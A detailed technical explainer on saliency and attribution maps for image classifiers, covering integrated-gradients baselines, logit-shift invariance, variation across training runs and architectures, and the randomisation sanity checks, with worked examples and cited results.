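Even with a fixed encoding, anyone using IG has to choose a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with a score near zero, so that the pixel scores add up to roughly the whole output. They say the baseline should also contain no signal, because a slightly altered picture of a microscope can have a score of zero for "elephant", and the map would then contain traces of the alteration. For object recognition, they acknowledge that random noise would qualify but recommend black, partly because it may give cleaner pictures of edges.

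These conditions still leave a lot of freedom. Take the score $x_1 - x_2$, which is high if the first pixel is bright and the second is dark, and the image (1, 0). Black, white and mid-grey all have a score of exactly zero and contain no pattern:

| Baseline | IG map of (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| White (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Grey (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

All three maps satisfy completeness. With a black baseline, IG assigns zero attribution to black pixels, as gradient × input does when black is encoded as zero.

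*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* relates the choice of baseline to what it means for a feature to be missing, and examines the assumptions behind several answers. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, proposes a uniform baseline meant to be as uninformative as possible. Xu (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, blurs the image progressively instead of fading it, so the user doesn't have to pick a colour. But blurring also assumes what a missing image looks like, and it treats fine detail as the thing to be explained. The network doesn't determine which baseline to use, because the baseline is part of what the user is asking. An IG map is incomplete without a stated baseline, since it explains the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline.

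### Adding the same amount to every logit

Kindermans and colleagues remark that even the gradient can differ between networks with different weights but identical predictions. This is wrong if the map shows the gradient of the output on which the networks agree, because equal functions have equal derivatives. But most gradient maps show the gradient of a logit, while the network's prediction is a set of probabilities. Different logits can give the same probabilities, so the gradients can differ even when the predictions are identical.

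Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add an arbitrary function $g(x)$ to the logits of all classes. The softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{S_c}}{e^{g} \sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c.$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every image, but changes the gradient of the logit for class $c$ from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$. If $g(x) = (v - \nabla S_c(x_0)) \cdot x$, the map for class $c$ at the image $x_0$ becomes $v$, which can be any map. For example, let the logits be $x_1$ for "cat" and 0 for "dog". Adding $5x_2$ to both changes the gradient map for "cat" from (1, 0) to (1, 5), although the second pixel still has no influence on the classification.

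Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified VGG19 without changing its predictions. They summed the activations in the top left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. In Grad-CAM maps computed from logits, the highlighted area moved to the upper left corner of the image, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Maps computed from probabilities did not change.

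The corner result is slightly puzzling. Grad-CAM's standard formula averages the gradient over all positions, so the added term should raise the weight of every feature map equally and brighten the places with the most total activation. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient would concentrate the map in the corner, so Lerma and Lucas may have used a variant of the method. The logit map changes with either formula.

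Nobody building a classifier in good faith would add such a term on purpose. But training wouldn't remove it, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities, which the term leaves unchanged, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the term is zero. Lerma and Lucas think something similar could arise by accident, though they don't show an example.

Srinivas and Fleuret asked why logit gradients look sensible if they can be changed arbitrarily without affecting predictions. They propose that $e^{S_c}$ acts as an unintended model of how common an image is within its class. The gradient of the cat logit then shows which changes would make the picture more typical of cats, including changes that would make it more typical of dogs by the same amount. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with penalties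 that improved or worsened this implicit model. They then deleted the pixels that each version's map ranked lowest and measured accuracy, which was highest for the versions with a better implicit model and lowest for the one with a worse model.

In a second test, they deleted pixels only from the ordinary ResNet's inputs, using each version's map to choose them. Maps from the networks with better implicit models were more reliable than the ResNet's own map for choosing pixels it didn't need. This result supports their view that the maps contain much information about images in general, but it could also mean that less noisy maps are better at picking out background.

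### Logits, probabilities or a difference

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers. The added term does not affect the probability's gradient, but that gradient shrinks towards zero when the network is confident. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that gradients of the training loss shrink in the same way, and that noise left over from training can then dominate them. Because of this shrinkage, Lerma and Lucas accept that Grad-CAM may do better with logits. They prefer probabilities for IG, which is less affected because it also collects gradients from parts of the path where the network is less confident.

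The shrinking matters less than it seems for a map made at a single image. The log-odds of a class, $\log\frac{P_c}{1 - P_c}$, depend only on the probabilities, and their gradient is

$$\nabla \log\frac{P_c}{1 - P_c} = \frac{\nabla P_c}{P_c\,(1 - P_c)}.$$

This is the probability map divided by one number, so the two maps look the same after rescaling for display, unless $P_c$ is so close to 1 that rounding errors dominate. For IG the choice matters, because the divisor varies along the path and changes how much each point contributes.

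*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that Grad-CAM and its relatives did better with probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients did better with logits, the reverse of what Lerma and Lucas suggest. Results for plain gradient methods fluctuated between the two. The paper also found that the output being explained is often left unspecified in attribution methods, which makes published maps hard to compare.

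The problem does not arise for networks that give each label its own yes-or-no probability, as many medical classifiers do, because each probability determines its logit. For softmax classifiers, a good alternative is the difference between two logits, $S_{\text{cat}} - S_{\text{dog}}$. Any term added to both logits cancels, and the gradient doesn't fade just because the softmax is saturated. The user has to choose the comparison class, and the map for "cat rather than dog" may differ from the map for "cat rather than fox".

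## Does the map depend on the architecture and on the random start of training?

Two networks with the same architecture and training images and nearly the same accuracy can have quite different saliency maps just because training started from different random weights. Changing the architecture can alter the maps further, sometimes because the new network relies on other parts of the image and sometimes only because its layers shrink or mix the image differently.

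If two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal in every training image, the functions $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ fit the training data equally well. Which one a network learns may depend on chance. The gradient map is (1, 0) for $f$ and (0, 1) for $g$. Both maps are correct because the two networks use different pixels. Unlike the equivalent networks discussed earlier, which agree on every image, these networks would disagree about a new image in which the pixels differ.

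### Training the same architecture again

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each copy started from different random weights, and all of them reached an accuracy between 87.4 and 89.1%. For each image, they computed the mean $\mu$ of the 30 gradient maps and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel, then divided the overall size of one by that of the other:

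$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}.$$

This signal-to-noise ratio averaged 0.59, so the variation between runs was about 70% larger than what the runs had in common. If each map is the mean plus independent noise, the cosine similarity between two runs' maps is about $\mathrm{SNR}^2/(1 + \mathrm{SNR}^2)$, or 0.26 here. For one picture of a golf ball, different networks highlighted areas that hardly overlapped, though Woerl and colleagues chose examples that showed high variability.

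They repeated the measurement for other networks and other methods, including LIME and SHAP, which use only the network's outputs for altered versions of the image. LIME hides random groups of pixels and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. SHAP estimates how much adding each pixel changes the output, averaged over many orders of adding the pixels.

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
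|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad, applied to IG | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

Grad-CAM has a large lead, but the measure may exaggerate it. Grad-CAM's scores are never negative, so differences between runs can't cancel in the mean. Even maps filled with unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a ratio of 1.7. Still, Grad-CAM's maps looked more alike when Woerl and colleagues compared them by eye.

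The variation persists with a slower, more conventional optimiser, which gave a ratio of 0.79 for ResNet18's gradient maps, so it does not come from one unusual training recipe. In another comparison, giving every copy the same starting weights raised the ratio from 0.69 to 0.83. The random choices made during training, such as which images to group into each batch, therefore cause much of the variation too. The VGG19 networks in the table used softplus instead of ReLU, so the jumps at the borders between linear regions can't be the whole explanation.

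Woerl and colleagues then trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, with one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters. Gradient maps were more reproducible in wider networks and less reproducible in deeper ones, but adding ReLUs or max pooling had the largest effect. Without them, the simplest networks are linear classifiers whose training loss has a single minimum, so every run reaches nearly the same solution.

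In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) retrained networks with a different random seed, dropout rate or order of training images. They then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks an IG or SHAP map came from. They scored the maps as 100% consistent if the classifier did no better than guessing, and 0% if it was always right. Neural networks averaged about 33%, while support vector machines, whose training loss has a single minimum, scored 94%.

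Two networks' maps can score low on this test and still look alike. If one network always gave a corner pixel slightly higher saliency than the other did, the classifier could separate their maps perfectly. Watson and colleagues also measured the classifier's accuracy on the same maps they had trained it on, which can overstate the separation when each map has thousands of pixels.

*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports simple correlations between the saliency maps of glaucoma classifiers trained on five overlapping subsets of a set of eye photographs. For VGG19 and InceptionV3, the median correlation between maps from two networks of the same architecture was generally between 0 and 0.25. It was higher for ResNet50 and Xception. The training images also differed somewhat between networks, so chance in training is not the only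 cause of the differences between maps.

### Averaging over images or over networks

SmoothGrad can make one network's maps more stable, but it can't remove a difference between two networks. In the example above, every noisy copy of the image has the gradient (1, 0) in $f$ and (0, 1) in $g$, so SmoothGrad returns those same two gradients as the maps at any noise level. In the experiments, applying SmoothGrad to IG helped somewhat on the small CIFAR-10 images, but not on Imagenette.

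Averaging the maps of $n$ independently trained networks keeps the shared signal and reduces this variation by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Three networks improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of only 1.7. Thirty networks improve it by a factor of about 5.5, which takes ResNet18's gradient maps from 0.59 to 3.2. Two such averages, from separate sets of 30 networks, would have a cosine similarity of about 0.91.

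For methods that are linear in the model, such as the input gradient and IG, the averaged map is exactly the map of an ensemble that averages the networks' logits. In the example it is (½, ½), which correctly describes $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ but neither $f$ nor $g$. Averaging therefore suits Woerl and colleagues' aim of learning what in the data predicts an outcome, such as which features of a tissue sample predict the course of a disease. Explaining why one network rejected a scan requires that network's own map, even if it differs from the maps of most retrained copies.

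### Depth and skip connections

Depth also affects how similar one network's gradients are at different inputs. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) computed the gradients of untrained networks that take a single number as input, at 256 evenly spaced values between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from each input to the next. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise. The gradient of a 50-layer residual network, which has skip connections, was in between.

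A gradient is a sum over the paths from the input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if it is open, meaning that every ReLU along it is on. When the weights are random, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so two inputs have similar gradients only to the extent that the same paths are open for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input switches on half the neurons in a layer, and that any two inputs have a quarter of the neurons on in common. Half the neurons that are on for one input are then also on for the other, so after $L$ layers, $1/2^L$ of the paths open for one input are open for both.

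A skip connection lets the gradient bypass the ReLU, whether or not the ReLU is active. If the direct route and the route through the ReLU contribute equally, the two inputs share $(1 + ½)/(1 + 1)$, or three quarters, of the gradient at each layer. Batch normalisation makes this shared part decay much more slowly with depth, because it scales the $l$-th layer's contribution down to about $1/l$ of the direct route's.

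| Network | Correlation of gradients at two inputs | 10 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $1/2^L$ | 0.001 | $9 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| Residual, no batch normalisation | $(3/4)^L$ | 0.06 | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Residual with batch normalisation | about $1/\sqrt{L}$ | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Two almost identical photographs usually activate far more than a quarter of the neurons in common, so the assumption about shared neurons does not suit them. The rates are for fully connected networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the problem to lessen during training. However, they found the same contrast between plain and residual convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs.

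Skip connections may therefore make a network's gradient maps steadier from one image to the next, but they don't make the maps more reproducible when someone retrains the network. In the table of signal-to-noise ratios, ResNet18's gradient maps score no higher than those of VGG19, which has no skip connections, and the much deeper ResNet101's maps score lower.

### Strides, pooling and patches

CNNs shrink their feature maps as they go, and this often leaves a grid in the gradient. One way to shrink a map is a convolution with a stride of 2, which moves its grid of weights two pixels at a time instead of one. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give the example of the weights

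$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

applied with a stride of 2 to a uniform image. Each pixel meets exactly one weight. If we add up the outputs and take the gradient, we get the same four numbers repeated across the image, a regular pattern that has nothing to do with its content. With the more common 3 × 3 grid, some pixels meet one weight, some two and some four, so the gradient again alternates from pixel to pixel.

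Max pooling has a similar effect. It passes the whole gradient to the largest number in each block, while average pooling divides it equally among all the numbers. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much fine, rapidly alternating detail the gradient contained at each layer of a ResNet50. The amount jumped at every max-pooling layer and was clearly lower when they used average pooling instead. The jumps appeared in an untrained network as well as a trained one, so they can't reflect what the network has learned.

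Vision transformers cut the image into a grid of patches, often of 16 × 16 pixels, and combine information across patches with a mechanism called attention. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compares maps showing which pixels in a training image influenced a prediction. The transformer's maps had a visible patch structure, unlike those of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, because the gradient reaches the pixels of each patch separately.

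Like the fluctuating gradients discussed earlier, these patterns are true derivatives, but they matter only for changes as fine as the grid. Herdt and colleagues tested three ways to remove the pattern from maps computed at hidden layers:

- The backward hook leaves the network's predictions alone. During backpropagation, it shifts the gradient at each strided convolution by zero or one position in each direction and averages the four versions.
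- The forward hook averages four shifted versions in the forward pass, so the smoother gradient is a true derivative, but of an altered network. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.3 to 53.3% for ResNet34 and from 76.2 to 73.0% for ResNet50.
- The bilinear surrogate replaces each strided convolution, except the first, with two ordinary convolutions and a smooth shrinking step between them. Herdt's team trained these parts to reproduce the output of the layer they replaced. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 73.1 and 76.1%.

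The surrogate's maps were smoother but not clearly better. Herdt and colleagues tested them with a deletion test and its reverse, an insertion test, which starts from a blurred image and reveals the highest-ranked pixels first. For DeepLIFT maps at hidden layers, the surrogate's insertion score was 2.1% higher on average (better), but its deletion score was 11.8% higher (worse). Herdt's team suspect that the original network relies on fewer pixels because its strides favour some of them. If so, the checkerboard contains some true information about the original network that the smoother map loses.

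Muzellec and colleagues instead filter fine detail out of the gradient. They score a map by its insertion score minus its deletion score. For each combination of network and method, they chose the filter's cut-off to maximise this same score, though on other images. On ResNet50, filtering raised the score from 0.18 to 0.28 for the input gradient and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. Filtering helped vision transformers less.

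### Comparing maps across architectures

Agreement between maps from different architectures seems to depend strongly on the task. In *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) combined the maps of 81 ImageNet classifiers into one consensus map per image and compared each network's map with it. For LIME, the cosine similarity to the consensus was 0.85 for DenseNet161 and ResNet152, 0.82 for VGG16, 0.73 for GoogLeNet and 0.59 for AlexNet. More accurate networks tended to be closer to the consensus (correlation of about 0.8). A map usually resembles an average more than it resembles another single map, so these numbers overstate the agreement between pairs of networks.

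Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used three of the same architectures and found much less agreement. They took six pretrained CNNs, kept the convolutional layers fixed, and trained a small network on top to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated images. They repeated this training ten times for each CNN. Across the ten versions of each CNN, correlations were 0.78 to 0.99 for Grad-CAM maps and 0.76 to 0.88 for LIME maps. Between architectures, correlations were low to moderate for Grad-CAM and low for LIME. For a method that masks small squares of the image, they were close to zero, except between VGG16 and VGG19 (0.35).

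The high agreement within an architecture is consistent with Woerl's results, because retraining only the top leaves the feature maps unchanged. Grad-CAM can then change only in how it weights them. The low agreement across architectures may be related to the networks' task. An ImageNet photograph usually contains one main object that determines the class, and the consensus maps of Li and colleagues closely matched the outlines of such objects. Signs that an image is artificial, however, could be anywhere in it, and different networks might detect different ones.

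Even within one medical task, how well the maps of two architectures agree can depend on how the data are presented. *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis* (2026) compares a CNN and a vision transformer trained on brain scans, using the 10% of pixels that score highest in each network's average map for Alzheimer's disease. On a scale where identical areas score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.1, the overlap reached 0.64 for gradient maps and 0.67 for LIME when the networks were given slices parallel to the face, but there was little or no overlap with slices from the side.

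The largest recent benchmark compares the methods' performance rather than their maps. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (*Does Explainability Transfer?*, 2026) ran 13 attribution methods on ResNet-50 and seven transformer-based networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They ranked the methods on each network by how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35, where identical rankings would give 1 and unrelated ones 0. The correlation was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2.

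Part of this disagreement comes from the test. The boxes covered 59% of the image on average, and eight of the eleven methods that can run on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92 on that network, so tiny differences decided their ranks. The networks also ranged from about 9 to 88 million weights, and Nishankar and colleagues say that their design can't separate the effects of architecture and size. Still, the result is a good reason not to choose a method for a transformer just because it did well on a CNN.

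### Different evidence or different wiring?

When two networks have different maps for the same photograph, they may be relying on different parts of it, or the attribution method may be responding to how their layers are connected. For the input gradient, different maps always mean that the networks compute different functions. But the functions may differ very little, as with the bilinear surrogate, whose outputs were almost the same as the original network's. To find out whether the networks rely on different evidence, we have to make visible changes to the image and compare their outputs.

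Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, compared 13 networks of similar size and accuracy. Their cross-testing method blurs a photograph, reveals its pixels in the order given by one network's map, and records how quickly another network's confidence in the class rises. If the revealed pixels produce high confidence in the first network but not in the second, the second requires other information to classify the image.

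Maps from VGG19 and an older ResNet50 worked well for all the networks, but maps from ConvNeXt, a newer CNN, worked much less well for the two older networks. Jiang's team conclude that the older CNNs use fewer features, most of which the newer networks use too. Or the older networks may just be worse at handling partly blurred images, because they trained with fewer kinds of altered images. ResNet50s with a modern training recipe formed a separate group from the older one, although their architecture was nearly the same. So some of the apparent effect of architecture may be due to training.

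Jiang and colleagues also divided each photograph into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence. They then removed more patches from these sets and counted the subsets that still kept at least half of the original confidence.

| Network | Patches in a smallest set | Subsets keeping half the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 7.2 | 330 |
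| ResNet50 (older training) | 7.3 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S trained to imitate a CNN | 5.8 | 468 |

ConvNeXt and the ordinary transformers lost confidence gradually as patches disappeared, while the older CNNs lost it quickly. Normalisation mattered more than the choice between convolution and attention. When Jiang's team replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, the number of subsets fell from 3,090 to 673 in a version of ConvNeXt and from 4,276 to 943 in a version of Swin. These counts depend only on outputs, so the change in normalisation led to networks that use the image differently. By contrast, Woerl and colleagues found that switching the type of normalisation in ResNet18 hardly affected how much gradient maps varied between runs.

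In the authenticity study, people's ratings of authenticity and image quality were strongly correlated, so a network could predict authenticity by tracking quality. Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the part of the ratings and predictions that quality explained. The remaining correlation between the two was 0.15 to 0.24 for four of the architectures, but only 0.01 for VGG16 and 0.03 for VGG19. The VGG networks had apparently learned to judge quality, so the architectures whose Grad-CAM maps differed most from the others also seem to have used different evidence.

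Grad-CAM's results on EfficientViT-B2 suggest the opposite. Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of each map's total score that fell on the object, which would be 0.18 for a random map. Grad-CAM's share was 0.58 on ResNet-50 but only 0.27 on EfficientViT-B2. VarGrad, which measures how much each pixel's gradient varies across noisy copies of the image, had a share of 0.58 on ResNet-50 and 0.57 on EfficientViT-B2. EfficientViT-B2's output therefore does respond to the object, and Grad-CAM's low share is probably a fault of the method rather than a sign that the network relies on the background.

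Nishankar's team blame EfficientViT's form of attention, which mixes information from the whole image into every cell of the last feature map. Grad-CAM assumes that each cell stands for the part of the photograph beneath it, which is no longer true after this mixing. The mixing can't be the full explanation, because the original vision transformer also mixes information from the whole image, and Grad-CAM's share there was 0.56.

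## What do the randomisation sanity checks test, and which methods pass?

The randomisation tests check whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two of them in 2018. In the parameter randomisation test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. In the data randomisation test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained one. The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. IG and gradient × input pass if the comparison accounts for the signs of the pixel scores, but their maps still look like the object in the picture when every weight is random.

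### What a map must respond to

The randomisation tests require a saliency map to change when the network's function changes completely. This is roughly the converse of implementation invariance, which requires equal maps for networks that compute the same function. A network with random weights classifies no better than chance. If a method gives it the same map as the trained network, the map can't contain any information about what the network learned in training.

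Such a map might still reflect the architecture, which the two networks share. Adebayo and colleagues would use it only where the architecture alone is enough to give a useful explanation. That rules out debugging, for example, because a faulty model and a sound one would get the same map.

A pass proves much less than a failure. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient. For example, a method that fed the weights into a random number generator and displayed the result would pass both tests. Failures are also open to dispute because Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of test tasks confounds the results.

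### Randomising the weights

The main experiment used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with a top-5 accuracy of 93.9%. Adebayo and colleagues randomised it in 17 stages, a procedure called cascading randomisation. They first replaced the weights of the layer that computes the logits, then also randomised the block below, and continued down until every weight, bias and batch normalisation constant was random. After each stage, they made a new saliency map of the same image. They drew the new values from a normal distribution with the extremes cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

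The first stage randomises only the top layer. This leaves all the trained feature detectors in place, but each logit now combines them at random, so the predictions are worthless. A map that explains a logit should already change at this stage.

It is hard to isolate the effect of randomising a middle block in a cascade, because everything above it is random too. Adebayo's team therefore also randomised one block at a time and kept the trained values everywhere else. They repeated both versions on small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, including a CNN with 99.2% test accuracy on MNIST.

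### Shuffling the labels

For the data randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7 and the next 3 labelled 0. A large enough network can memorise these labels, and the researchers trained each network until it reproduced more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance.

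Training shaped the resulting weights, so they are not random, but a digit's shape is no longer related to its label. If a map is the same for this network as for a normal one, it can't show how the normal network relates shapes to digits.

### Measuring whether two maps are alike

Adebayo's team compared maps by eye and with four measures:

- Spearman correlation without signs takes the absolute value of each pixel's score, ranks the pixels, and correlates the two rankings.
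- Spearman correlation with signs ranks the pixels from the most negative score to the most positive.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average, the contrast and the pattern of two maps within small windows. Identical maps score 1.
- The HOG measure uses histograms of oriented gradients. It divides each map into cells of 16 × 16 pixels, records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction, and correlates the records. It responds mainly to outlines.

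The correlation depends heavily on whether the scores keep their signs. If randomisation reversed the sign of every score, the correlation would be 1 without signs and −1 with them.

Adebayo's team compared the maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise to find out what scores unrelated maps would get. For the gradient, gradient × input and IG, all four measures were within 0.005 of zero. However, noise is a weak baseline, because two smooth maps without negative values can score highly just by being positive nearly everywhere. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), for example, tested a vision transformer with built-in saliency maps. After full randomisation, these maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, but the top tenth of the pixels overlapped by only 0.109, where chance would give 0.10, and the rank correlation was negative.

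### The results of 2018

| Method | Top layer randomised | Whole network randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | changes drastically | noise |
| Grad-CAM | changes drastically | unlike the original |
| Gradient × input, IG | object still visible | object still visible, signed correlation near zero |
| Guided Backpropagation | hardly changes | distorted, but still resembles the photograph |

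Shuffling the labels divided the methods in broadly the same way. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, while the IG and gradient × input maps still showed the digit.

The entry for Guided Backpropagation differs from what the paper first reported, which was that randomisation had no effect at all. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf got different maps in *When Explanations Lie* (2019) and traced the discrepancy to a bug in the original code. Guided Backpropagation does ignore the weights of the higher layers, but randomising the lower layers distorts its maps. Adebayo and colleagues have since published a correction, but they consider their conclusions unchanged because the map of a fully random network still closely resembles the input image.

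The evidence on Guided Grad-CAM is weaker. A peer reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues noticed that its Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to its Guided Backpropagation maps. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, so it should be blank wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero, but the paper's maps were bright in one such corner. A correct Guided Grad-CAM map takes its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation, so the detail will probably survive randomisation. The region it highlights should change, because that comes from Grad-CAM, which passed.

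### Multiplying by the image

For a linear model with weights $w$, the gradient map is $w$ and the IG map is $(x - x') \odot w$, where $x$ is the input and $x'$ is the baseline. (Adebayo et al. mistakenly give half this value for IG, which would violate completeness.) Randomising the weights turns the gradient map into noise. With a black baseline, it turns the IG map into the photograph multiplied by noise, where the image is often still recognisable.

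Adebayo and colleagues isolated this effect by removing the network altogether. They took an image $x$ and two unrelated random vectors $u$ and $v$, and compared $x \odot u$ with $x \odot v$. We can work out the result for a simple image in which a share $p$ of the pixels is white, with value 1, and the rest are black, with value 0. If the noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, the Spearman correlation without signs is

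$$\rho = \frac{3(1 - p)}{3(1 - p) + p^2}.$$

About a fifth of the pixels in an MNIST digit are not black, and $p = 0.2$ gives a correlation of 0.98. The black pixels share the lowest rank in both maps and the white pixels fill the top ranks, so the noise's ordering of the white pixels has little effect on the correlation. If the maps keep their signs, the correlation is exactly zero on average, because the black pixels are in the middle of both rankings and the noise puts each white pixel above or below them at random.

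Two maps that have only the image in common can score 0.98 on one measure and 0 on another. This is why integrated gradients and gradient × input get such different results with and without signs. A comparison that ignores signs mostly measures whether the two maps are blank in the same places.

A reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper objected that the effect depends on MNIST's large black areas, and it should indeed be weaker for photographs. If brightness is spread evenly between zero and the maximum, the ordinary correlation between the absolute values of the two products is about 0.3 for normally distributed noise. That is far below 0.98 but still enough for a viewer to make out shapes.

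### Edges from a single random filter

Some maps show outlines even though they are not multiplied by the image. Adebayo and colleagues found that these maps can look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. Edges often lie on the object that determines the class, so a viewer who expects an explanation can easily mistake them for one.

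A one-layer network shows where the edges can come from. Let a 3 × 3 filter with weights $w_{kl}$ slide across a grey image, apply a ReLU at each position, and add up the results:

$$z_{ij} = \sum_{k,l} w_{kl}\, x_{i+k,\,j+l}, \qquad f(x) = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{ReLU}(z_{ij}),$$

where $k$ and $l$ run from −1 to 1. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the ReLU at position $(i, j)$ is on and 0 if it is off. Pixel $x_{ij}$ contributes to nine of the sums. It enters $z_{i-k,\,j-l}$ with the weight $w_{kl}$, and only matters there if that ReLU is on. Away from the image's borders, the gradient is therefore

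$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k,l} w_{kl}\, a_{i-k,\,j-l}.$$

This formula contains the on/off states of the nine ReLUs around the pixel, but not the pixel's brightness. In a uniform area, all nine ReLUs have the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. The gradient changes where some are on and others are off, which often happens at an edge.

We can check this with a single row of pixels and the filter (2, 1, −2). The row has four dark pixels of brightness 1, followed by four bright ones of brightness 4. Away from the ends of the row, the filter's sums are positive except at the last dark pixel (2 + 1 − 8 = −5) and the first bright one (2 + 4 − 8 = −2), so those two ReLUs are off. The gradient is 1 in the flat areas, but −1, −2, 2 and 3 at the four pixels around the edge. If the row goes from bright to dark, all the ReLUs stay on and the gradient doesn't show the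 edge. A single filter therefore detects only some edges, but a layer with many different filters would detect most of them.

The edges in this example are correct, because the network does respond differently to pixels near an edge. A reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper pointed out that such a network is little more than an edge detector followed by pooling. The derivation also doesn't carry over directly to deep networks. Because the example network simply adds up its ReLUs, each one receives a signal of +1 in the backward pass, so Guided Backpropagation has nothing to discard and its map is the same as the gradient. In a deeper random network, the signals have random signs, and the two methods give very different maps.

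### How Guided Backpropagation rebuilds the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what happens when the signs are random. Their network has one convolutional layer with filters $w_i$, a ReLU, and a final layer that multiplies the output of filter $i$ at patch $y_j$ of the image by a weight $V_{ij}$. All weights are random, with a mean of zero. In the map, patch $j$ receives

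$$\sum_i h(V_{ij})\, w_i\, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y_j > 0],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the filter's ReLU is on and 0 otherwise. The gradient uses $h(V) = V$, whereas Guided Backpropagation uses $h(V) = \mathrm{ReLU}(V)$.

For the gradient, the weights $V_{ij}$ are as often negative as positive, so their contributions tend to cancel and leave only noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative weights and adds up the remaining filters with positive weights. Each of these filters has a positive product with the patch, so it points roughly in the patch's direction. For example, take the patch (1, 1) and the four filters (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Only the first two have a positive product with the patch, and their sum is (1, 1), which equals the patch. With random filters, the weights differ, but the average over many filters still points in the direction of the patch. When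 the reconstructed patches are put back in their positions, the map looks like the photograph, whichever logit it is supposed to explain.

The copy isn't exact because the average depends on the direction of $y_j$ but not its length, so a faint patch contributes as strongly as a vivid one.

Small filters matter because fewer are needed to cover all directions. Nie and colleagues estimate that around a thousand filters are enough to recover 3 × 3 colour patches with an error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random CNN with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons that each received the entire image.

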